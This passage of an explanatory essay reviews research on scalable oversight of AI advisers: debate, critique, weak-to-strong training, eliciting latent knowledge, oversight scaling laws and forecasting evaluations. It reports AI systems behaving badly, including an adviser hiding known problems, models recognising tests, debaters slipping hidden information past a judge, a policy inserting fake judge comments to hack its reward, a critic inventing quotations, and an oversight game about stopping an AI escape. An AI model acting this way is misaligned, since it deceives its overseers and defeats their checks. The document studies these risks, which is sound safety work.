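*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) cites theoretical work by Voudouris and others showing that a judge's systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, a problem known as judge hacking. The same work suggests that a diverse jury may reduce the risk. If five judges are each wrong 20% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong about 6% of the time. The majority would still be wrong 20% of the time if all five made the same errors.

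In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues tested whether rhetorical tricks could sway human judges. They generated 68 debates about detective stories, in which one AI debater accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. In most of the debates, one side used padding, jargon, logical fallacies or a strong early framing. Each of 369 people judged one debate. The tricks moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not it was right, with an uncertainty range of 2.9 to 14.2 points. None of the four tricks had a statistically significant effect by itself.

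Liu and colleagues kept only manipulations that swayed at least one AI judge. They also left the other side's speeches unchanged, so that side could not object to the padding or point out the fallacy. Both choices may have made the manipulations look more effective than they would be in a live debate. But a system trained for months to win might find much more effective ones.

A correct verdict doesn't fully protect the judge. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) studies a version of doubly-efficient debate in which the adviser reports probabilities and loses if the judge finds one too far from the truth. The adviser can shift each report slightly within the permitted margin, still win, and use the shifts to convey information unrelated to the question. The total information conveyed can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Holland and colleagues propose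 checking for shifts that persist over several rounds, which leaves the adviser less room to do this but gives the judge more work.

Debate can also fail to expose an adviser like the one described earlier, which mentioned only two of the ten problems it knew about. If the question is only whether the successors passed their tests, the opponent has no reason to raise problems that don't affect the answer.

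### Learning from a weaker teacher

Critique, decomposition and debate are meant to improve the judge's decisions, while developers who use weak-to-strong training accept that the judge will make mistakes. A person or weaker model labels a set of examples, some of them wrongly, and the developers train the stronger model on the labels in the hope that it will learn the right lesson anyway. The stronger model may already have learned, for example, what makes a computer program secure. The labels then only have to indicate which question people want answered, and the model may get examples right that the person or weaker model got wrong. Elasky and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Burns and others as evidence that weak supervision can bring out a strong model's abilities.

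Suppose the teacher is right 70% of the time, and the model would be right 90% of the time if trained on perfect labels. If it reaches 85% when trained on the teacher's labels, it has closed three-quarters of the gap. Researchers can calculate this fraction only if they have the right answers. The approach works best when the teacher's mistakes are random, because the model can't learn to predict those. If officials consistently give higher marks to confident forecasts, a capable model can learn and repeat that habit.

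### Knowledge that a model keeps to itself

A model may know something that would change a decision and never say it. Researchers call the problem of getting a model to report what it knows "eliciting latent knowledge". Suppose a company asks its model whether the model's successors are safe. The successors behave well in tests only because they recognise the tests, and the model can tell this from the test records. Its developers have trained it to be honest by rewarding answers that human reviewers confirm. But the reviewers saw only good behaviour, so they marked "the successors are safe" as correct, and the model was rewarded for giving that answer.

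Training on human reviewers' judgments can't distinguish a model whose answers reflect the information it has from one whose answers match what the reviewers would conclude. The two models give the same answer on every example the reviewers understand, and when the reviewers are wrong, the model that matches their conclusion scores higher.

Barnes and Christiano ultimately wanted a way to learn anything a model knows from a manageable number of human judgements. They distinguished knowledge that comes from step-by-step reasoning from knowledge that comes from patterns in data. Debate suits reasoning, because an opponent can dispute a step. But a model trained on a million accident reports might detect that a project resembles the ones that failed, without having any steps for an opponent to dispute. Its warning could be the best advice the ministry gets, but the ministry would be unable to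 distinguish it from a groundless one.

### Which of the ministry's questions these methods reach

The methods differ in how far they would help with the four kinds of question in the eight-week example:

| Method | Checkable now | Checkable only later | Never clearly checkable | Turning on values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Critique** | Finds errors that officials can confirm | Finds faults in the data and reasoning | Finds contradictions and missing evidence | Finds overlooked consequences |
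| **Decomposition** | Reaches an answer if the parts are small enough | Settles the parts about past and present | Settles a few background facts | Separates the facts from the value judgement |
| **Debate** | Can settle it if the argument is stable and the judge sound | Tests the evidence but not the outcome | Tests the evidence, but the verdict may depend on persuasion | Shows what each choice costs |
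| **Weak-to-strong training** | Works measurably | Needs past outcomes to measure success | Gives no way to measure success | Learns the teacher's values |
| **Eliciting latent knowledge** | Would reveal hidden test problems | Would reveal the model's real estimate | Would reveal its real opinion | Would reveal what it expects each choice to cause |

The last row describes what a solution would provide, since none of these methods guarantees that a model will reveal what it knows.

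Long forecasts are hard to check through debate because a debate has to end in something the judge can see. Irving and colleagues give the example of a coin toss, which nobody can usefully debate if the coin stays hidden. If the question is whether the successors will speed up research fivefold within a year, debaters can argue about how fast earlier models improved and whether the company chose its figures fairly, and the judge can check those points. But the judge has no record against which to check the last step, the inference from past models to machines that don't yet exist. Forecasts also combine many weak pieces of evidence. Debaters can state their confidence in each piece so that an opponent can attack overconfidence, but Irving and colleagues warn that people often find such arguments hard to judge.

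One proposal is that a judge should reward a debater for admitting ignorance if the debater can show that the ignorance is justified. A minister who learned in the second week that nobody can forecast the speed-up could spend the remaining six weeks designing a trial she could stop. Judges would have to apply this rule carefully, since always accepting "nobody knows" would make debates useless and never accepting it would reward false confidence.

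Value questions are difficult for a different reason: the judge's last answer is a preference. Two judges might reasonably disagree about how much risk of catastrophe to accept for faster medical research, whereas the answer to a calculation is right or wrong whoever gives it. Irving and colleagues also doubt that argument would move people away from mistaken moral views, since people tend to judge an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion. A debate could still show a minister that she is about to accept a risk from AI that she would refuse from a nuclear power station, but she would then have to decide which limit to change.

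## Experiments on whether weaker judges can spot bad advice

Researchers usually test debate and similar methods by giving a judge a question with a known answer, letting one or two AI systems argue about it, and counting how often the judge answers correctly.

### People judging unfamiliar technology

Carro and colleagues tested 507 people on claims about technologies that few of them knew much about, such as quantum computers and mirror-image molecules. Each person saw two statements and chose the one they thought was true. In one pair, the first statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the second was that it funded research into them and then gave up. Some participants then read a debate in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposite statements, with three turns of up to 100 words each. Others questioned a single copy that defended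 one statement. Everyone then chose again.

| Method | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Single advocate | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, then group discussion | 52.0% | 62.2% |
| Debate, then majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Debate, then vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Debate improved individual judgements by 16 percentage points, which is statistically significant, while the single advocate didn't help. But guessing would score 50%, and the debate group happened to start below that. The percentages imply that 92 people judged a debate individually, and that 38 were right beforehand and 53 afterwards. Getting 53 out of 92 right isn't clearly better than guessing. The 9-point gap between the final scores for debate and the single advocate could also be due to chance in groups this small.

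People who read a debate before a group discussion improved too, from 52% to 63%, though that gain wasn't statistically significant. Debate therefore probably helps people, but nobody yet knows by how much, and those who judged alone were still wrong about two times in five.

The voting results come from regrouping answers that Carro and colleagues had already collected, and they are about what arithmetic predicts. If three people are each right 61% of the time and their errors are independent, their majority is right about 66% of the time. Discussion didn't improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before and 62.2% after. A ministry that used debate could therefore ask several officials to read the same exchange and vote before discussing it.

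Officials could also record how confident they were. In the pooled results, people who were at least 85% confident after a debate were right 75% of the time, compared with 61% overall. People were that confident in only 28% of judgements.

### Judging a single adviser

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as the judge in consultancy, who hears a single advocate. Consultancy is therefore the closest of these methods to ordinary AI advice. Carro and colleagues' version was harsher than ordinary advice in one way, because they made the advocate defend the false statement half the time. A ministry's adviser would choose its own answer and would presumably be right more often than that.

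An earlier experiment separates cases where the adviser was right from cases where it was wrong. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, to judge claims about the disease with help from GPT-4o. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% over 448 sessions with debate. It fell from 61.4% to 60.0% over another 448 with a single adviser, which again argued for a randomly chosen side. The table shows how often people with a single adviser ended up right.

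| | Adviser argued for the right answer | Adviser argued for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Person was right at first** | 89.6% | 49.3% |
| **Person was wrong at first** | 74.7% | 18.9% |

A wrong adviser talked people out of about half of their correct answers. People could still distinguish good advice from bad somewhat. When the adviser disagreed with them, they adopted its view 75% of the time if it was right and 51% of the time if it was wrong.

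Based on these figures, people would get about 82% of the answers right with an adviser that was right 95% of the time, if they responded to it in the same way. That is better than the 61% they managed alone, but worse than the 95% they would get by always accepting the advice. Using their own judgement would be better than always accepting the advice only if the adviser were right less than about 70% of the time. The poor results for a single adviser therefore mean that these judges were a weak safeguard against an adviser that was often wrong, not that AI advice is useless.

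People might learn to distrust an adviser that gives bad advice, but only if they find out when it is wrong. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) found that an assistant that always gave wrong advice still persuaded people 48% of the time when nobody told them the correct answers.

Debate also made judges' confidence more accurate. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, which penalises people for being confident and wrong, so lower is better. Judges scored 0.231 after a debate and 0.335 after hearing a single adviser. The second score is worse than the 0.25 they would have got by putting every claim at 50%.

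These benefits were clearest for people with mainstream views. A single adviser reduced their accuracy from 63% to 56%, while debate raised it from 64% to 71%. Sceptics improved with both methods, and the difference between the methods was not statistically significant. Each person judged several claims, so the 448 sessions are weaker evidence than sessions with 448 different people would have been.

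### Evidence that the judge can't see

Two sets of experiments from 2024 help explain why debate has a mixed record. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) asked judges questions about science-fiction stories that only the AI systems could read. The systems could quote from the story, and a tool checked whether each quotation was genuine. Human judges answered 60% of the questions correctly without help, 78% with a single AI adviser and 88% with a debate.

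In this task, each debater had a reason to quote passages the other would rather leave out, and the judge could trust the quotations. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, used weaker models as judges on nine kinds of task, including mathematics, logic and science questions. Debate did better than a single adviser on all of them, but the single adviser was wrong half the time, so a fairer comparison is with a judge who answers without help. Compared with an unaided judge, debate helped when the judge couldn't see a source text, and gave little or no advantage when nothing was hidden from the judge.

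The company holds test records that the ministry's officials haven't seen. A debate could reveal the damaging ones if the opposing system had access to them and officials could confirm that they were genuine. But even with all the records, officials may not know what they imply about the successors, and the 2024 results give much less reason to expect debate to help with that.

Kenton and colleagues also let a single adviser choose which answer to defend, as a real one would. The judges were equally convinced by right and wrong answers. When an opponent argued against the chosen answer, the judges accepted right answers slightly less often but rejected wrong ones much more often.

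Khan and colleagues found that judges of debates became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive, because the debaters improved more at defending right answers than wrong ones. But judges who heard from only one adviser became less accurate as that adviser became more persuasive. An AI company that makes its adviser more convincing could therefore make it more dangerous to consult without an opposing adviser.

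### When a critic helps

Elasky and colleagues looked more closely at the harder case, in which the judge can see everything. A strong model wrote a solution to a programming problem or logic puzzle and argued for it. In the debates, a critic then said whether it agreed with the solution and why, and a weaker model decided whether the solution was correct. No model had to defend an answer it had not chosen.

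The scores are macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge can't do well by approving everything. The table shows how much adding the critic changed the scores, compared with when judges heard only the model that wrote the solution.

| Adviser and critic | Judge | Task | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 |
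| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 7.3 to 14.0, depending on the judge's instructions |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 (not statistically significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (not statistically significant) |

The critic helped only in the three pairings that met both conditions mentioned earlier, where it classified solutions better than the judge did and the judge checked its claims. Every model was better at checking solutions than at writing them, so that ability alone didn't make a critic helpful. In two pairings, the critic made no difference because it classified solutions only about as well as the judge did alone.

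In the three successful pairings, judges nearly always worked through the problem themselves before reaching a correct verdict. The gpt-oss judge did so in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts when it heard only the adviser, but in 16% to 31% when it also heard a critic, because it tended to summarise both sides' arguments instead. Officials might do the same if they received a polished objection along with a polished recommendation.

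Both conditions failed in the same two pairings, so the experiment can't show whether one matters more than the other. Five pairings are also too few to establish a general rule. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal's *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026) adds a mathematics test and describes the requirement more simply, as a minimum level of ability in the judge.

A single critique produced nearly all the benefit. Letting the adviser and critic reply to each other made no measurable difference, and judges reached the same verdict with and without the replies in 94% to 99% of cases. Judges did need someone to look for faults. On the programming problems, replacing the critic with a second adviser that defended its own solution didn't produce the same benefit.

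In the successful pairings, the share of incorrect solutions that judges approved fell by 7 to 10 percentage points with the critic's help, while they rejected correct ones about as often as before. Approving a faulty solution is the kind of error a ministry would most want to avoid. Before relying on a critic, officials could test it on old cases with known faults to see whether it finds faults they miss, and whether they check its objections or simply repeat them.

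### Using a weaker model as the judge

Officials don't have time to judge every answer an adviser gives, so a ministry might use an older model it trusts to judge the newer one. Carro and colleagues tried this with the same debates they had shown to people, and the results varied widely. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, which is no better than random guessing.

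Most of these models had little to gain because they already knew most of the answers. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps more when it supplies missing information than when it has to correct a mistaken belief. In separate trials, they instructed some models to hold a false general view, such as that nobody has ever built a supersonic aircraft, to see whether debate would change their answers. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy in these trials fell from 13% before the debates to 8% afterwards, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 4% to 20%.

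Panels of seven model judges were no more accurate than panels of three. When copies of one model had to reach a consensus, accuracy fell from 49% to 44%. In three-member panels that didn't have to agree, the only judge with the right answer gave it up 26% of the time, while the only judge with the wrong answer corrected it 18% of the time. Discussion did raise accuracy from 58% to 64% in panels of seven that mixed different models. The models were also assigned different personalities, so it is unclear which kind of variety helped.

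Weak judges may do better if the advisers cooperate. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes a method in which two models work through their disagreement step by step and try to reach a shared answer. With the weakest judges, it did 6.3% better than debate on average, perhaps because they found an agreed chain of steps easier to follow than an argument. With stronger judges, it did slightly worse. This comparison used only one pair of advisers, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. The method also gives judges little protection if both advisers make the same mistake, since there would be no disagreement to resolve.

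### How success falls as the gap grows

The gap between officials and their advisers will probably keep widening. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to estimate how much harder oversight becomes as it does. They used Elo ratings, which chess organisations use to predict results. If an overseer has rating *o* and the system it oversees has rating *s*, then

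> chance that the overseer succeeds = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((*s* − *o*) ÷ 400))

With equal ratings, the overseer succeeds half the time. With a rating 400 points lower, it succeeds one time in eleven.

As a model's general ability rises, its skill at overseeing and its skill at evading oversight improve by different amounts. Engels and colleagues therefore rated each model separately in the two roles across four games and measured how each rating rose with general ability. They used the results to estimate an overseer's chance of success against a system with 400 points more general ability.

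| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the one secret enemy in a group of players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot malicious code hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-played story | 9.4% |

Debate looks much safer than the other games, although a judge who picks a side at random would be right half the time. A more encouraging result is that on one set of questions, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters won no more often. In Backdoor Code, attackers gained more from extra ability than overseers did because their malicious code worked more often. The code that worked was no harder to spot.

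These estimates already assume that people take smaller steps when those would work better than bridging the whole gap at once. A trusted model could oversee one slightly stronger than itself, which would then oversee the next. The company in the eight-week example might propose something similar for its successors. But every step has to succeed. If each generation had a 10% chance of getting a dangerous flaw past the one before, the chance that at least one had done so would exceed 50% by the seventh.

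In these experiments, the effect of a capability gap depended heavily on the task, so a method that works for judging factual claims may fail at finding sabotage. The exact percentages matter less, because they come from lines fitted to the results of models available by early 2025, which were playing simplified games and had been told to deceive.

### Training an adviser against a critic

A developer can also use a weaker judge to train the adviser, rewarding the adviser whenever the judge approves of its answer. This risks reward hacking, in which a model learns to exploit the judge's mistakes instead of giving better answers. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether a critic could prevent this. They trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition mathematics, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite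 as judge.

Without a critic, the adviser's accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then declined, even as the judge gave it higher and higher marks. The adviser had learned to insert comments written as if they came from the judge, and less than a third of the way through training, about 90% of its answers contained them. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

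In debate training, the same model also learned to act as a critic, a role that earned a reward when the judge rejected the adviser's answer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level, and the judge remained about as reliable as at the start. Training with an exact answer checker reached 77.3%, so debate closed slightly under half the gap.

The stability matters more than the gain of two percentage points, which is small. Developers can stop training when they see accuracy on mathematics problems start to fall, but with strategic advice they would see only the judge's rising scores and might keep training long after the adviser had begun to get worse.

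However, the critic didn't become honest. It was instructed to confirm correct solutions but rewarded for getting them rejected, and it ended up quibbling over the wording of problems. In early trials with no word limit, it won nearly every time by writing at great length. Kenton and colleagues had to limit critiques to 150 words, and they think a critic trained without such limits would probably learn to exploit the judge by default. They cite similar work by Wells and others in which the adviser's accuracy improved but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

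With a weaker judge, the critic began inventing quotations, and the judge often believed them. Letting the adviser reply helped in that case, although replies had made no difference in Elasky and colleagues' experiments. A weak judge may need the adviser to answer false accusations that a stronger judge can check directly.

In another test, Kenton and colleagues told the adviser to give wrong answers. During training, the adviser stopped following the instruction and went back to solving the problems, apparently because that was an easier way to win. This is mildly reassuring, but an instruction is much easier to train away than a goal that a scheming model has reasons to hide.

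### From test questions to policy advice

All these experiments differ from policy advice in ways that could make officials do better or worse than the participants. Carro's participants read at most 600 words of argument, and Rahman's spent about 11 minutes on each claim. Officials would have eight weeks, and could rerun a safety test or question the company's staff. They might also improve with practice, whereas each of Carro's participants judged only one exchange.

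However, the participants only had to choose between two statements, one of which was true, whereas a minister has to consider options that nobody has mentioned, using forecasts that neither side can prove. The debaters in the experiments with people were also told to defend a side, and nobody had trained them over many rounds to win. Kenton and colleagues warn that, outside mathematics, judges may find it much harder to tell sound arguments from merely plausible ones.

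Bodkin and colleagues, who reviewed the field in October 2026, say there is no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight methods like these in production. Companies don't publish everything about how they train their models, so one may be doing it privately. But a ministry can't assume that debate has made its adviser more honest, and would have to arrange its own checks.

One inexpensive check would be to have a capable model from another company write one critique of each important recommendation, then have several officials check the objections and vote separately. If the officials did only as well as Carro's participants did with weighted voting, they would still be wrong about a third of the time.

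## Can advice be tested when no one knows the right answer?

Researchers can score debates and critiques on test questions because they already know the answers. Nobody has correct answers to check strategic advice against, and waiting to see what happens helps less than people might expect.

Suppose one adviser says that approving the company's application carries a 1% risk of catastrophe, and another says 10%. The government approves it, and ten years later there has been no catastrophe. The first adviser gave this outcome a 99% chance and the second gave it 90%, so it was only 1.1 times as likely under the first estimate as under the second. Officials have therefore learned almost nothing about which adviser to trust. To show with 95% confidence that the risk was below one in a thousand, they would need about 3,000 similar approvals without a catastrophe.

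The outcome also depends on how the government responds. If it refuses the application because an adviser warned of disaster, nobody can find out whether the warning was right. If it approves only the applications that its adviser rates as safe, it will never learn whether the adviser was wrong about the others.

Most proposals for testing advisers therefore use questions that resemble the important ones but have answers people can check.

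### A ladder of forecasts

In an essay for Forethought, Lukas Finnveden sorts forecasts by how long people have to wait for the answer, and suggests using the short-term ones to improve the long-term ones.

The shortest-term forecasting questions are about what tomorrow's newspaper will report. AI systems could write these questions, other systems could answer them, and others could mark the answers after reading the next day's paper. This would produce enough data for models to learn forecasting from practice alone, including rules of thumb that nobody can put into words.

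Forecasts for the next one to twelve months would produce too little data for that. But researchers could tell different systems to reason in different ways, check that they do, and see which ways work best. For example, one system might start from how often similar events have happened, while another argues from a single close analogy.

For forecasts more than a year ahead, the results come too late to train on, so people would have to judge the reasoning themselves. They could use what the medium-range forecasts had taught them about which kinds of argument succeed. Finnveden wants people to be able to understand these lessons. An official who had learned that arguments from analogy usually do badly could apply that to a ten-year forecast. But if a 100,000-word prompt improves medium-range scores and nobody knows why, people have little reason to expect it to improve ten-year forecasts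 too.

The last step of the ladder is the weakest, because an argument that works over six months may fail over ten years. Suppose a country's policy has a 3% chance of changing each month. A forecaster who always predicts no change will be right 83% of the time over six months, but only 3% of the time over ten years. Short-range tournaments reward this habit. In the spring 2026 tournament on Metaculus, a forecasting platform, 67% of the yes-or-no questions resolved as "no", and Metaculus told its own bots that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo. This advice may be terrible for forecasting a transition, even though it is sensible for forecasting a quarterly sales figure.

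Finnveden would also use medium-range forecasts to test the people who receive the advice. One team would make an adviser as subtly misleading as possible, and researchers would see whether users noticed or ended up with terrible forecasts. If users were fooled, Finnveden thinks we should assume that a scheming model could also fool them about the medium and long term, and probably about the short term in rare, high-stakes situations.

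### How AI forecasters compare with the best people

AI systems are now about as good as the best human forecasters on the lower steps of the ladder. Metaculus runs tournaments in which a team of ten professional forecasters competes with a team of the ten best bots, which it selects using a separate set of questions. In the spring tournament, the two teams both answered 99 questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. The professionals' forecasts were hidden from the bots. For a yes-or-no question that resolves as "yes", the bot team's score is

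> 100 × ln(bots' probability ÷ professionals' probability)

where ln is the natural logarithm. A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better. The results below come from Metaculus and from Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. The last column converts each average score into the probability the bots would have given to what actually happened if the professionals had given it 60%.

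| Tournament | Bot team's average score | Bots' equivalent of the professionals' 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | 54% |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | 55% |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | 50% |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | 49% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 59% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 60% |

The summer gap is far too small to distinguish from luck. When Wilson ranked everyone separately, human professionals still took the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine of the top ten in the spring. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, much worse than the ten best, so a ministry should choose its AI forecasters by their records instead of averaging as many as it can find.

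Other comparisons have similar results. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) reports that in late August AI agents held five of the top ten places in the summer Metaculus Cup, including first. He works with a company that makes one such agent, but a year earlier he had written that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several systems were statistically level with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. One system, from Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions taken from prediction markets. These questions often concern one-off events, for which past figures are less useful.

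The July result is weaker than it sounds, because the superforecasters made their predictions in 2024 and the AI systems answered later questions. The Forecasting Research Institute adjusted the scores for difficulty, but acknowledges that the adjustment becomes less reliable over time, and planned a new round with superforecasters for the autumn. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that every claim of parity compares AI systems with these old predictions instead of with superforecasters working at the same time. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but the objection is sound. The Metaculus tournaments don't have this problem, since people and bots answered the same questions at nearly the same time.

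### Forecasts that depend on a decision

A minister mainly wants to know what will happen if she approves the application and what will happen if she doesn't. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions about a year earlier, they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The experts he spoke to expect gradual improvement and think the systems are still behind top superforecasters. They hope to have better measurements in a few months.

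Even an accurate answer to an "if" question can mislead. Suppose half of all applications come with good safety tests and carry a 1% risk of an accident, and the other half come with bad tests and carry a 10% risk. Suppose also that the government's decision has no effect on the risk, perhaps because refused companies simply move abroad. Governments approve 90% of the applications with good tests and 10% of those with bad tests. The forecasts would then be:

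> risk if approved: (0.45 × 1% + 0.05 × 10%) ÷ 0.5 = 1.9%
>
> risk if refused: (0.05 × 1% + 0.45 × 10%) ÷ 0.5 = 9.1%

Both figures are correct, and a minister who read them might conclude that approval makes accidents much less likely. To learn what her decision would change, she has to compare applications whose tests were equally good. Many other factors also matter, and ten yes-or-no factors can combine in 1,024 ways. Nobody would ask people for that many forecasts, but an AI system could produce them fairly cheaply. Alexander says at least one company tries something like this, though there are no studies of how well it works.

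The Forecasting Research Institute is studying this question with Freeciv, a clone of the strategy game Civilization. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what follows, which nobody can do with a real country. Success at the game would be weak evidence of success in government. But the researchers want to know how much accuracy falls when forecasters move from ordinary questions to questions about causes, and that drop might be similar in the game and in government.

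The ministry has a further problem because its questions are about AI itself. Alexander writes that both human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, top forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, seven famous problems in mathematics that include the Riemann hypothesis, before the end of the year. Events with a 5% chance happen one time in twenty, and some experts deny that there is any general failure. Still, a forecaster with an excellent record on elections and petrol prices may deserve much less trust on questions about AI systems that design their successors.

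### Models that know nothing after a certain date

Researchers could test ten-year forecasts today if they had a capable model with no information about the last ten years. Finnveden suggests training models without any data from the last 3, 30 or even 300 years. The models could then forecast events that happened after their data ends, and researchers could see which methods work over long periods. *Vintage Large Language Models* proposes the same kind of experiment with a model whose training data ends in 2019.

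This could also make up for a shortage of human track records. In his essay for Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt points out that styles of reasoning are hard to compare because the people who use them have rarely made many predictions. Researchers could have an AI system with an old training cutoff reason in each style and see what it predicts.

Developers have started to build such models. *Introducing talkie* presents one trained only on text from before 1931. According to Boing Boing's *Talkie is an AI language model trained only on pre-1931 texts*, its developers measured how surprising short descriptions of later events were to the model. Surprise rose after the cutoff, especially for events in the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. These results show that events after the cutoff were less familiar to the model, but they do not show how to forecast such events.

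Keeping later facts out of a model's training data is difficult. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) reports that a model trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875 still produced the phrase "Digitized by Google". Newspapers also update old articles online, so a page with the right date can contain later news. Dating an article too early is worse than dating it too late. If developers label a 1935 article as 1925, the model may learn what it is supposed to predict, whereas the opposite mistake only leaves it with slightly less to learn from.

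Old-data models have also been much weaker than ordinary ones. *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* narrowed the gap by training larger models on a trillion tokens, or fragments of text, with a new cutoff for each month from 2013 to 2024. These models are still small by current standards, with at most 4 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A method that helps them may not help a stronger model.

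Historical questions also provide less independent evidence than their number suggests. Researchers could ask a model trained only on text up to 1930 a thousand questions about the 1940s, but the Second World War would affect hundreds of the answers. A method that happened to predict the war would look very accurate, and researchers could not rerun the decade to check whether it had been lucky.

### Work that experts can check

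Forecasting is only part of a strategist's job. Greenblatt proposes wider tests of whether AI systems are good enough for people to defer to. He assumes that developers have already ruled out scheming by other means.

One test uses a field that people understand better than AI safety, such as string theory, which physicists have studied for decades. Developers would remove the field's later results from a model's training data, give the model only the early, confused understanding of the field, and see whether it makes sensible progress on its own. Greenblatt expects tests of this kind to be the most thorough, though they may be hard to set up. They also measure research ability better than strategic decision-making.

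Developers could also give the AI systems trial projects in the field where they will work, as an employer might try out a job candidate. These projects are more realistic but harder to grade. Employers know roughly how people vary, so they can guess a good deal about a candidate from a month's work. People have much less experience of how AI systems vary, so an AI system's good work on one project is weaker evidence of how well it will do on the next.

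Unpublished research provides another test, since a model can't have learned the answers from the internet. Greenblatt mentions two AI safety organisations, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Center on Long-Term Risk, whose unpublished work may resemble the hardest research people would want AI to do. A model could try to reproduce their findings or improve on them. A match would show that the model can reach the experts' conclusions, but the experts may be wrong on questions like these.

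Finally, developers could weaken their supervision on purpose. Suppose they train one model using reviewers who can check only one-hour tasks, then give it ten-hour tasks and check the results carefully. They train another using reviewers who can check ten-hour tasks, and test it on hundred-hour ones. If 95% of the work is acceptable both times, they have some reason to hope that careful supervision of hundred-hour tasks will produce good work on thousand-hour ones. If the figure falls from 95% to 80%, they should expect it to be lower still for thousand-hour tasks. Greenblatt would like a graph of how behaviour depends on the difficulty and length of the task and the quality of supervision, though he doubts the results will be so tidy.

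This is the most promising of his tests for hard-to-check questions, because it measures how models behave once their reviewers can no longer follow them. However, somebody still has to check the harder tasks in the experiment, so the graph can't extend to tasks that even the best experts can't check.

### A trial one-fifth as long

Developers can run long trials because AI systems work so fast. Greenblatt considers a trial a fifth as long as the period people plan to rely on the systems. Suppose that period is five months, the systems work at 50 times human speed, and 10,000 copies will run at once. To save computing power, the trial uses only 500 copies.

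| | Trial | Planned period | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar time | 1 month | 5 months | 5 |
| Work by each copy, at human speed | About 4 years | About 21 years | 5 |
| Number of copies | 500 | 10,000 | 20 |
| Total work, at human speed | About 2,100 years | About 208,000 years | 100 |
| Worst plausible mistake | A bad report | An unsafe successor | No meaningful figure |

A system that stays sensible through four years' worth of work has to stay sensible for only five times as long. That is a modest increase, and Greenblatt doesn't consider it the main difficulty. The higher stakes are harder to test. Developers wouldn't let the systems build a more powerful successor or lobby a government during a trial unless earlier tests had already made them confident, so even a longer trial would leave out the actions that matter most.

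Greenblatt thinks the main difficulty is checking the work. In some of the relevant fields, checking a project that would take people several years might take many months or years. Even if reviewers could check work ten times as fast as people could do it, the trial above would need 210 person-years of review. Thirty officials working for four weeks could complete about 1% of that. They could review a sample instead, but it may miss a bad decision that the rest of the work depends on.

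### Missing flaws in research

The obvious remedy is to have AI systems check the work. *Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) tests how well they can do this. It takes experiment designs from highly rated machine-learning papers and pairs each with a version that contains a deliberate flaw. A typical design is about 1,050 words long, and the flaw changes about 2% of the text. Models read both versions and have to pick the sounder one.

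The benchmark has 1,858 pairs, and a model got credit for a pair only if it chose correctly whichever version came first. Guessing would score 25%. Anthropic's Opus 5 scored 77.9%. The older Opus 4.6 scored 43%, although it was right about 66% of the time when each order counted separately.

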